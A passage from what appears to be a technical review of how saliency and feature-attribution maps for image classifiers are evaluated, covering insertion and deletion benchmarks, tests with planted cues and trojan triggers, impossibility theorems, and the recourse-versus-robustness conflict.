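
| Method | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ViT-Base insertion | ViT-Base deletion | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.248 |
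| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.145 |

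On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. The correlation between the methods' insertion and deletion rankings is −0.15 for ResNet-50, 0.46 for ViT-Base and 0.19 for CLIP. So on ResNet-50, a method's insertion rank doesn't help predict its deletion rank.

Redundant evidence can produce some disagreement, as in the three-pixel example, but the shape of the maps probably matters more. Inserting the pixels in Grad-CAM's smooth highlights reveals a solid piece of the object, which looks fairly natural. Integrated Gradients picks out scattered pixels, and deleting them covers the photograph in specks that may confuse the network regardless of what they hide. This explanation does not account for the same benchmark's results on a small set of breast images, where Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern, with the worst insertion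 score (0.474) and the best deletion score (0.411).

The results do not carry over well between networks either. Guided backpropagation has the best average rank on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base. Its insertion and deletion scores on ViT-Base and CLIP are identical to the plain gradient's, most likely because those transformers have no ReLUs for it to modify. The average ranks call for some caution because two of the six measures they combine, AIC and PIC, are equal in every row, so one measure effectively counts twice.

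Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Raw scores can also be hard to compare between papers. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of 0.320 in this benchmark but 0.154 in a 2025 paper by Zhang and Mcmillan, who used randomly chosen plain colours as the blank image.

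### Maps optimised for the test

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) searched directly for the map with the best insertion score. For each of five sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image, their program looks for the set of pixels that gives the class the highest probability when the rest of the image is a plain colour. It forces each set to contain the smaller ones, then averages all five into a map.

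On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the resulting maps scored 0.849 on insertion, while the best existing method scored 0.566. They were noisy and fragmented, and their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison. When Zhang and Mcmillan gave the program completely black images, it found "evidence" for a class in 93% to 98% of them, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence, but the mask can select black pixels that form a pattern against a coloured background, and the network responds to that pattern.

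They attribute this to the insertion test measuring only the output (external faithfulness), since a masked image can produce the right output through different computations inside the network. They therefore also measure internal faithfulness, or how closely the activations for the masked image match those for the original. On VGG16, the average squared difference between activations was 3.619 for the unconstrained maps, 0.755 for Grad-CAM and 1.173 for Integrated Gradients.

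One of their fixes blocks any search step that would switch on a unit that was off for the original photograph. This reduced the difference to 0.629 and the false explanations of black images to at most 0.4%. With this fix, the insertion score on ResNet-50 was 0.626, still higher than any existing method's, and the deletion score was 0.093. Integrated Gradients had a better deletion score, 0.065, but the lowest insertion score.

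The black images are convincing evidence that a high insertion score can be meaningless. The activation measure is more debatable, and Zhang and Mcmillan call it a proxy. If a network detects grass but gives it no weight in the decision, a faithful map will leave the grass out. The activations of the grass detectors then drop, and the map gets a worse score for a change that had no effect on the network's answer.

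The same concern applies to the explainer that Schinagl and colleagues trained directly on the deletion and insertion tests. Its maps follow object outlines, but good scores on those tests only show that the training worked. Independent evidence requires a different kind of test, such as one with planted evidence, where the right answer is known in advance.

### Why this class and not that one

People often want to know why a network chose one class over another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this question ("Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?") from "Why Husky?" and the broader "Why Dog?". They find that existing measures of faithfulness mostly address "Why Husky?", and propose four new measures to cover the other two questions.

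The right order of pixels can differ between the questions. Suppose a pixel $a$ shows fur and a pixel $b$ shows a pointed ear, and the scores are

$$S_{\text{husky}} = 3a + b, \qquad S_{\text{shih-tzu}} = 3a$$

At the image (1, 1), deleting the fur first lowers the husky score from 4 to 1 and then to 0, which gives an area of 1.5. Deleting the ear first gives scores of 4, 3 and 0 and an area of 2.5. A smaller area is better, so by this test a map should rank the fur first. But the difference between the two class scores is $b$, which drops to zero when the ear is deleted and doesn't change when the fur is deleted. A deletion test on this difference therefore favors deleting the ear first, with an area of 0.25 against 0.75.

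Standard deletion tests track the probability of the class, which depends on the scores of all the other classes too, but the curve does not show which of them gained. The probability of "husky" might fall because the picture now looks more like a shih-tzu or because it looks more like a crossword puzzle. For "Why husky rather than shih-tzu?", the same test could record the difference between those two scores at each step. For "Why dog?", it could record the total probability of all the dog breeds, which would rightly stay the same if deleting an ear only turned a husky into a shih-tzu.

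## Tests in which the right answer is known

A deletion test can give a good map a bad score, because removing pixels may confuse the network. To avoid this problem, experimenters can instead set up the data or the network so that only certain pixels can have influenced the prediction, then check whether the map highlights them. It is hard to make sure that the network has no other way to reach its answer.

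### Cues that the network has to use

Planting a cue in the images is not enough to make the right answer known, because the network may not use the cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, where a specialist cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its images. The timestamp predicts cancer, so the network may learn to look for it, but it may look at the tumours instead.

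Zhou and colleagues found that earlier datasets did not determine which part of an image a network had to use. In the dataset from Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), a network classifying the background could use an object in the foreground but did not need to. In one that Adebayo and colleagues built in 2020, the background always revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird. Zhou and colleagues showed that a network trained on this second dataset could do well from the background alone or from the animal alone, so nobody could say which one a map ought to highlight.

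They solve this by making the cue the only useful part of the image. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss. Then they altered every image labelled "positive", for instance by adding a watermark. The bird no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration will be right only half the time on average. If it classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly, it must be using the alteration, because the chance of guessing that well is below 1 in $10^{43}$. The pixels that deserve credit include every place where the alteration could appear, since the network can also rely on its absence.

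Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks (ResNet-34) on images with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70 or so networks that passed 95% accuracy, they measured how much of the map's total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the altered region. None of the five methods they tested consistently came close to 100%. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP that uses test images as baselines. On average, it put 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%.

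The maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. SHAP also highlighted watermarks more strongly as the text grew from 7 to 15 pixels, which is unfortunate because people most need help with cues too faint to notice for themselves. The other methods and alterations showed no consistent trend.

However, a target of 100% may be too strict, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, while a map explains the score itself. Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is $10w + a$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and $a$ is a feature of the bird between −1 and 1. The watermark decides every prediction, but a correct gradient map still gives the bird 1/11 of the attribution. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall this explains.

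### A block that contains no evidence

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) began with DiffROAR, a variant of the ROAR test, which retrains a network after removing pixels. DiffROAR trains one network on images that keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on images that keep only the pixels with the smallest. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, and it is positive when the gradient map is useful.

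For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest when the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. But as with ROAR, a retrained network may use different features from the original, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset for which the right answer is known.

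Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blacked out the null block. The gradient maps of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

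This seems to happen because the digit can appear in either place. When Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also shows where the evidence would be in other images.

They prove that this can happen in a simpler setting. Suppose an image has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A very wide network with one hidden layer has a solution that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large at all of the first five positions. The plain sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ behaves the same way. If the 1 is at position 3, the derivative at position 4 is correctly just as large, because changing the number there would change the score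 just as fast. But the number at position 4 contributed nothing to this prediction.

Adversarial training removed the leakage in this setting too. This is probably because a network can resist small disturbances at the empty positions by keeping its score flat there, which makes the derivatives zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also solves the ten-number example, since the empty positions are zero, but it does not solve BlockMNIST, where the null block is not blank. Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block in ordinary networks.

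The occlusion result is surprising, because occlusion highlights a region only if covering it changes the output. Unless the display exaggerated tiny changes, the class score must have depended on the null block even though the predictions did not. The network can also use the pattern of lines to identify which block does not contain the digit. Some of the highlights may therefore be accurate, and the dataset's known answer, like that of Zhou and colleagues, applies to predictions rather than scores.

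### Mosaics and disconnected pictures

One can also combine ordinary photographs. Arias-Duart and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arrange four of them in a two-by-two mosaic and request a map for one class. Their score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on pictures of that class. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, add negative attribution. For example, a map for "tabby" on a mosaic of two tabbies and two sports cars might have these totals:

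| | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby pictures | 6 (true positive) | 1 (false negative) |
| Sports-car pictures | 2 (false positive) | 3 (true negative) |

The precision is 6/8, or 75%, and the specificity is 3/5, or 60%. Both measures rest on the assumption that evidence for a class lies mainly in its own pictures. The scoring also favors negative attribution on the cars, although the correct value is zero if the "tabby" score does not depend on cars.

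Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show how the first assumption can fail. One of their grids contained two dogs of different breeds, and the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs could be right.

Rao and colleagues changed the network to rule this out. In a setting called DiFull, each of the four pictures goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification layer, so it cannot affect the scores for the other three. The target class also appears in the opposite corner, which shows whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class. They produced 2,000 maps per method.

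Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients kept almost all their attribution in the correct picture because the derivatives for disconnected pixels are zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE did worse because a random mask that shows the correct picture often shows parts of the others too, so they also receive attribution. Grad-CAM highlighted the duplicate in the opposite corner. LRP passed in its usual configuration, but Rao and colleagues show that rewriting the network without changing its output can make LRP assign attribution to pixels that have no influence.

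Results were similar in a milder setting where neighbouring pictures can influence each other slightly. Passing either test is only a minimum requirement, because a map could highlight the wrong part of the correct picture and still get a perfect score.

With ordinary, fully connected grids, the gradient-based methods applied at the pixel level did little better than spreading the credit evenly over the four pictures. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer instead, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network.

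Blurring the maps also helped. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients for the pixels beat Grad-CAM after a blur 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid, because positive and negative specks largely cancelled outside the target picture but left a positive total inside it. Blurring did not work for gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation, which shifts activations so that their signs are less meaningful.

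### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, for example, so the researchers measure a part's importance by how far the class score falls when that part is missing. The redrawn picture has no grey hole where the part was, and the training images also include incomplete birds, so such pictures are not new to the network.

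The known answer here comes from measuring each network rather than from how the species differ. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Their correctness measure compares how the map ranks the parts with how the parts rank by measured effect. All the methods were weak on this measure. They tended to find the important areas but did not reliably rank them by importance.

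BagNet, which scores small patches separately, had the best overall result, and Chefer and colleagues' method for transformers came second. Among the methods that work on any of the three standard networks, Integrated Gradients did best on average, but the ranking changed from network to network. These general-purpose methods consistently did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50.

If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, as in the two-ear classifier, a map that correctly divides the credit between them gets a poor score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge assuming a simplified model in which each part acts separately. They suggest that the weak results may reflect both errors in the methods and the limits of describing a network with one number per part.

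### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) used networks with trojans. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone implants, usually by tampering with the training data, so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer when it sees a trigger such as a small patch. When the trigger works, the attribution map should highlight the trigger.

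One study compared maps from 16 methods with masks that were 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and averaged the difference over all pixels. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

A map can show the trigger clearly and still score worse than a blank map on this measure. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, the blank map's average error is 0.05, while a map with a value of 1 on the whole trigger and a faint 0.06 everywhere else has an error of 0.057. The result is good evidence that most of the maps contained a lot of stray attribution, but weaker evidence that they would fail to reveal the trigger.

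A trigger also fails on some images. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used trojans to test other interpretability tools, lists eight triggers that were everyday objects, such as a fork or a donut, with success rates from 17.6% to 42.8%. On an image where the trigger fails, a correct map need not highlight it.

### Why an object's outline is not the answer

Many evaluations use a reference that is much easier to produce, a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, and count highlights inside it as correct. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that the network may use different features than people do, such as the grass around a cow. A map that highlights the cow would then be wrong but get a high score, so overlap with the outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

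*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) uses object outlines to measure "coherence" and separate tests to measure faithfulness. It compares ordinary training with contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent images of the same class similarly. Contrastive training tended to give more faithful maps, but the results for coherence were inconclusive.

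### From planted evidence to ordinary photographs

Some failures follow from how a method is calculated, so one can predict where else they will occur. Grad-CAM highlighted areas that could not affect the prediction, both in DiFull and in the dead strip of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network. It did so in both cases because it averages derivatives over positions. The same error can therefore affect ordinary photographs in a network like VGG16, but not at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet.

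Stray attribution also recurs across the tests with planted cues, BlockMNIST, ordinary grids and triggers. Integrated Gradients looks much better in FunnyBirds, probably in part because that test adds up the signed scores within each body part, so positive and negative specks can cancel, as they do in a blurred map. Zhou and colleagues added up magnitudes, which cannot cancel. Totals for a region therefore seem more trustworthy than scores for single pixels.

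The ranking of methods changes from test to test. Occlusion passed DiFull and was the best at finding triggers, but it highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST. LRP was the best on ordinary grids, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. With weaker versions of those rules, it did poorly at the pixel level.

Success on these tests is weaker evidence than failure about how a method will perform on ordinary photographs. A planted watermark has sharp edges and a known position, but a natural cue may be a texture or a kind of lighting that covers the whole picture. Real faults may not resemble trojans either, so the SaTML competition's organisers describe their test as a basic sanity check.

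Natural cues also tend to come in groups. Zhou and colleagues tested this case by letting the bird predict the label too. Using Shapley values, they calculated that the planted cue should get at least half the credit even when the bird predicts the label perfectly. But their calculation gives the cue half the credit even if the network ignores it, because the cue still predicts the label. Conditional Shapley values have the same defect. Once several cues predict the label well enough, the design of the data no longer determines which ones the network uses.

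Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before using it to explain the real model, by training another model that has to use a known cue and checking that the method finds it. This test is most informative if the planted cue resembles the one the developer is worried about, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a slight change in colour.

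## What an attribution can and cannot prove about a model

A method that finds the planted cue in a hundred test networks may still fail on the next one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, has no mathematical guarantee against such failures.

They imagine a user who consults a map to answer a yes-or-no question about a network, such as "Would changing this pixel by up to 0.1 change the 'dog' score?" The user is in effect running a statistical test. The true-positive rate is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and the specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. (Statisticians also call the first rate sensitivity, a word that elsewhere in this subject means a derivative.)

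Let $F_1$ be the networks for which the true answer is yes, $F_0$ those for which it is no, and $h(R)$ the probability that the user answers yes after seeing the map $R$. Then

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(R(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big(1 - h(R(f))\big)$$

where "inf" means the lowest value over the set, so each rate describes the network on which the user does worst. The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear, that the set of possible networks is rich enough, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the question is about. Under those conditions,

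$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{true-positive rate}$$

Someone who ignores the map and answers yes 70% of the time already meets this bound, with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and no way of reading the map can guarantee better rates.

### Three networks with the same map

If an image has only one pixel, completeness requires that pixel's attribution to equal the image's score minus the baseline's score (or minus the average baseline score, if there are several baselines). The attribution therefore depends only on the scores at the image and at the baselines, not on the model's scores between them.

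Suppose the pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and the question is about values from 0.7 to 0.9. Here are three possible networks:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises to 0.5 at mid-grey, then stays flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: stays at 0 until 0.7, then rises steeply | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: rises to 1 at 0.7, then falls steeply | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

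Near the image, brightening the pixel doesn't change the score in A, raises it in B and lowers it in C, but the pixel's share is 0.5 in all three. If a user who sees 0.5 answers "yes, the score would change" with probability $p$, the user is right for B with probability $p$ and for A with probability $1 - p$, and these add up to 1, which is the bound.

The share can also take any value while the function stays the same near the image. If A's score at black were −10 instead of 0, and it still climbed to 0.5 by mid-grey, the share would be 10.5 for a pixel that has no effect on the score near the image. A network with one or two ReLUs can compute each of these functions.

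### The premises

*Prospector Heads* (2024) deliberately uses an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear, and cites these theorems as a main reason. Giving up completeness takes a method outside the theorem, but the method may still have the same problem. Occlusion is not complete, yet for a network that uses only one pixel, the effect of removing that pixel is the same difference, $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, so occlusion also gives A, B and C identical maps. Taking absolute values of an Integrated Gradients map, or rescaling it, also breaks completeness, but identical maps remain identical when processed the same way.

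Linearity extends the argument to many pixels. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel, then each pixel's share depends only on its own term, and changing that term far from the image can give the share any value. (If linearity has its usual weighted-sum meaning, this step also needs the dummy axiom.) Using a method that isn't linear doesn't help much. Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, still satisfies completeness and dummy, and those two axioms already give A, B and C the same map if the networks ignore every other pixel.

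A better objection to the richness premise is that training might rarely produce anything like A, B and C, even though neural networks can represent them. The theorem already fails for linear classifiers, where the share is $w(x - \bar{x})$ and dividing by the distance recovers $w$. Extending the objection to neural networks requires a limit on how quickly the slope of the score can change. Suppose the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of brightness. A share of 0.5 over a distance of 0.8 means an average slope of 0.625, and the slope at the image can differ from the average by at most $0.8K/2$. Brightening the pixel slightly is then certain to raise the score only if $K$ is below about 1.56. In an ordinary ReLU network the slope jumps, so no finite $K$ limits its rate of change.

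Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They start with the models a user considers possible, keep those that give the known prediction for the input, and then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step leaves a less complex set, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but it is if the tree is known to be shallow. They suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust a model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their analysis is for tabular data, and they leave its consequences for image classifiers to future work.

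The theorem applies only to questions that satisfy its premise about the baseline. For a user who wants to know how the score would change if the pixel were black, the pixel's share against a black baseline is exactly right for all three networks, because each score would fall by 0.5. This is another reason to choose a baseline that fits the question. Averaging over many baselines doesn't restore a guarantee for questions about small changes. If one baseline in ten lies outside the range of the question, a network's score can be 10 higher at that baseline, which lowers the pixel's average share by 1 without changing any score within the range.

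Finally, the theorem is about the worst case. A medical test with a specificity of 90% is right for 90% of healthy patients on average, but here a single worst-case pair of networks determines both rates. The theorem would still hold even if maps were right for nearly every network that anyone trains. The worst case matters to an auditor because a company that chooses its own model can choose a worst-case one. For a developer who trained the network in good faith, the theorem means only that the map needs other evidence to support it.

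### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions for single pixels could be used to infer how trained image classifiers respond to changes in those pixels. All the methods performed close to chance. This goes beyond the theorem because nobody had designed these networks to make the methods fail.

It is less clear that testing single pixels is fair. People rarely ask about one pixel, and most pixels in a photograph have such a small effect that its direction may depend on which few ReLUs switch. The test can also be unfair to methods that use a black baseline, because they must assign zero to every black pixel. On a mostly black picture, such as a handwritten digit, they could not show what brightening most of the pixels would do, even if they worked perfectly.

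Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so larger regions have no worst-case guarantee either. But the experiments don't show that maps do as badly for whole regions in ordinary networks, and the tests with known answers suggest they do better. In the FunnyBirds tests, methods tended to find the important areas even though they ranked the parts poorly. The single-pixel results are a good reason not to read anything into one bright pixel on a heatmap.

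### Derivatives and direct questions

The same paper also shows that plain gradients can be used to correctly answer questions about infinitesimal changes. At 0.8, the derivatives of A, B and C are 0, 5 and −5, so a gradient map distinguishes the networks, which Integrated Gradients could not do.

Most users want to know about larger changes, though, and the derivative alone does not show how far it can be trusted. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit, a derivative of $g$ correctly predicts whether the score rises or falls for changes smaller than $2|g|/K$. With $g = 5$ and $K = 100$, that is a change of 0.1. This requirement is weaker than the one for shares, because the limit on how fast the slope changes has to hold only near the image instead of all the way to the baseline, but some limit is necessary. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative if the model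 could be any differentiable function, and that they become informative when both the gradients and the curvature are known to be low. The two papers are mathematically consistent, because a derivative is exact at one point but does not determine how an arbitrary function behaves elsewhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, in which the user states the question precisely, changes the relevant features, runs the network on each altered input and looks at the scores. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features. Testing every combination of three values per pixel takes 59,049 runs for ten pixels and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

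The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the question, though. A pixel in a standard greyscale image has only 256 possible values, so trying them all takes 256 runs. Checking whether the network still recognises a cow on sand instead of grass takes one run per picture of sand. A thousand random changes to a region are usually enough to estimate how often such changes alter the prediction, to within about three percentage points, however many pixels the region contains. The computation grows exponentially for questions about *every* possible change, such as whether any alteration of a region could flip the label.

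Someone also has to think of a direct question before asking it, a limit the theorem does not address. A heatmap might draw attention to a watermark that nobody would otherwise have thought to test. Researchers can use the map to find a suspicious feature and then test that feature directly, so they don't rely on the map as proof. The test still needs a sensible replacement for the feature's pixels.

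Researchers have begun to prove some narrower claims. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) lists work certifying that an explanation holds when features are added or removed, that it contains no unnecessary features, or that the score ranking is robust. It describes this literature as still emerging.

### Each method approximates a different neighbourhood

If A, B and C get the same map from one method and different maps from another, it is natural to ask which method is better. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that the question has no answer until someone specifies which altered images matter. They show that eight methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear function $g$ to the network $f$ over some collection of altered images $x_\xi$:

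$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the random alteration and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two functions. The methods differ only in which alterations they use and whether they match the network's scores or its slopes.

| Method | Altered images | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Image plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
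| SmoothGrad | Image plus larger noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME with continuous noise | Image plus larger noise | Scores |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies faded by any amount | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Copies faded very slightly | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Copies with random sets of features missing | Scores |
| Occlusion | Copies altered one feature at a time | Scores |

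Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and FullGrad do not fit this description.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the error that the best linear function makes over all inputs. For example, suppose $f(z) = z^2$ for a pixel between 0 (black) and 1. The gradient at $z = 1$ gives the line $2z - 1$, which is accurate nearby but off by 1 at $z = 0$. The line $z - 1/8$ is never off by more than 1/8, but it has the wrong slope at $z = 1$. The theorem is modest, since it amounts to the fact that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter to anyone. But it explains why methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly.

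Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a test called model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear network to return the network's weights. Gradients and SmoothGrad pass, while Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion return each weight multiplied by its input. For continuous data such as pixel values, they therefore recommend gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME over the other methods, unless those are modified. This advice assumes that the user wants to know how sensitive the score is to each input. For a user who wants to know how much each input contributed to the score, the weight times the input is the right answer.

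They also give a more worrying example for methods that only switch features on and off. Suppose the score is $\sin(2\pi z)$, where $z$ is the pixel's value. If $z = 1$, the score is 0 whether the pixel is present or black. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP therefore all give the pixel an attribution of zero, although the derivative at $z = 1$ is about 6.3.

Their experiments used two tables of data, one on life expectancy with 20 features and one on home loans with 24. When they replaced the features ranked least important with zeros, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise to those features instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best therefore depended on how the test altered the features. This could also explain some of the disagreement among deletion tests for images, though these experiments did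 not use images. A paper should therefore state which alterations its attributions describe, and the ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey asks authors to report assumptions of this kind.

### Stable maps and useful advice

Two properties of attributions that both seem desirable can also conflict. Recourse is a change a person can make to get a different decision, and an attribution provides it if moving the input in the direction of the attribution can improve the outcome by enough. An attribution is robust if it varies continuously with the input, without jumping between nearly identical inputs. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some continuous models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

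The example behind the proof uses only one feature, $x$, and the score is $x^2$. Suppose a person can change $x$ by at most 1 and needs the score to rise by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 raises the score by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. Moving left by 1 raises it by $1 - 2x$, which is enough if $x \le 0.25$. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere in between, and there it gives no direction, although moving either way would work.

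Fokkema and colleagues show the same problem with images. In their example, a website accepts a profile photograph only if the squared difference between the person's average brightness and the background's is large enough. For one rejected photograph, every method they tried gave a flat map. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave zero everywhere, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel the same large positive value. None of these maps would help the user, because brightening the whole picture equally does not change the contrast, while darkening the background would have got the photograph accepted.

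This makes it harder to interpret the experiments in which tiny changes to a photograph rearranged its map. Some of those changes in the map may be noise, but a recommendation of the nearest fix has to change abruptly wherever two fixes are equally near. SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must fail to provide recourse for some models. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first when it conflicts with continuity. They also suggest returning a set of options, such as "darken the background or lighten it", which can change gradually even where a single recommendation cannot. They prove that the conflict disappears if the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, one with no dents or holes, because there is then always a single nearest acceptable input. Few image classifiers are likely to meet this condition.

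### From the model to the data

Many people use heatmaps to learn about the world, such as which part of a scan reveals a disease, but this requires a further inference from the model to the data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. One training run may produce a network that uses the left pixel, and another may produce an equally accurate network that uses the right one. A ranking has to change between runs to be faithful to both networks, because putting the same pixel first each time would be wrong about at least one of them.

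*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its four-line proof has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean, but the check cannot confirm that a particular dataset meets the assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are rarely identical, but they are correlated strongly enough for the result to be a concern. The result does not prevent us from explaining one fixed network, but it does mean that one network's map is poor evidence that the highlighted pixels are the ones that carry the information. Comparing maps from several training runs would show how much they vary.

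A network can also rely on pixels that carry no information about the class by themselves, as the linear model did with most of the features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset. Suppose pixel $a$ contains a signal from the dog plus the brightness of the room, and pixel $b$ contains only the brightness. The score $a - b$ cancels the brightness and leaves the signal. If the signal is 1 and the brightness is 0.3, the shares of the score measured against a black image are 1.3 for $a$ and −0.3 for $b$, even though $b$ is unrelated to the presence of a dog. Statisticians call $b$ a suppressor variable.

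*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats the credit given to suppressors as a defect of gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It says pixel-deletion tests share the problem, so they would not expose it. Whether this is a defect depends on what the map is taken to show. A map that credits the suppressor $b$ is faithful to the network, because the network uses $b$ and blackening $b$ changes the score. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the map that the tissue at $b$ is a sign of disease, and making the map more faithful would not prevent that mistake.

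## Finding the features a classifier relies on across many images

A heatmap can reveal a suspicious feature for someone to test directly. But each heatmap covers only one image, so it does not show how often the classifier relies on that feature or what the classifier does on other images. Few people have time to look through thousands of heatmaps, so researchers have tried to combine them.

### Grouping heatmaps by strategy

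*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarises small patches of the image statistically and applies a linear model to the summary. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

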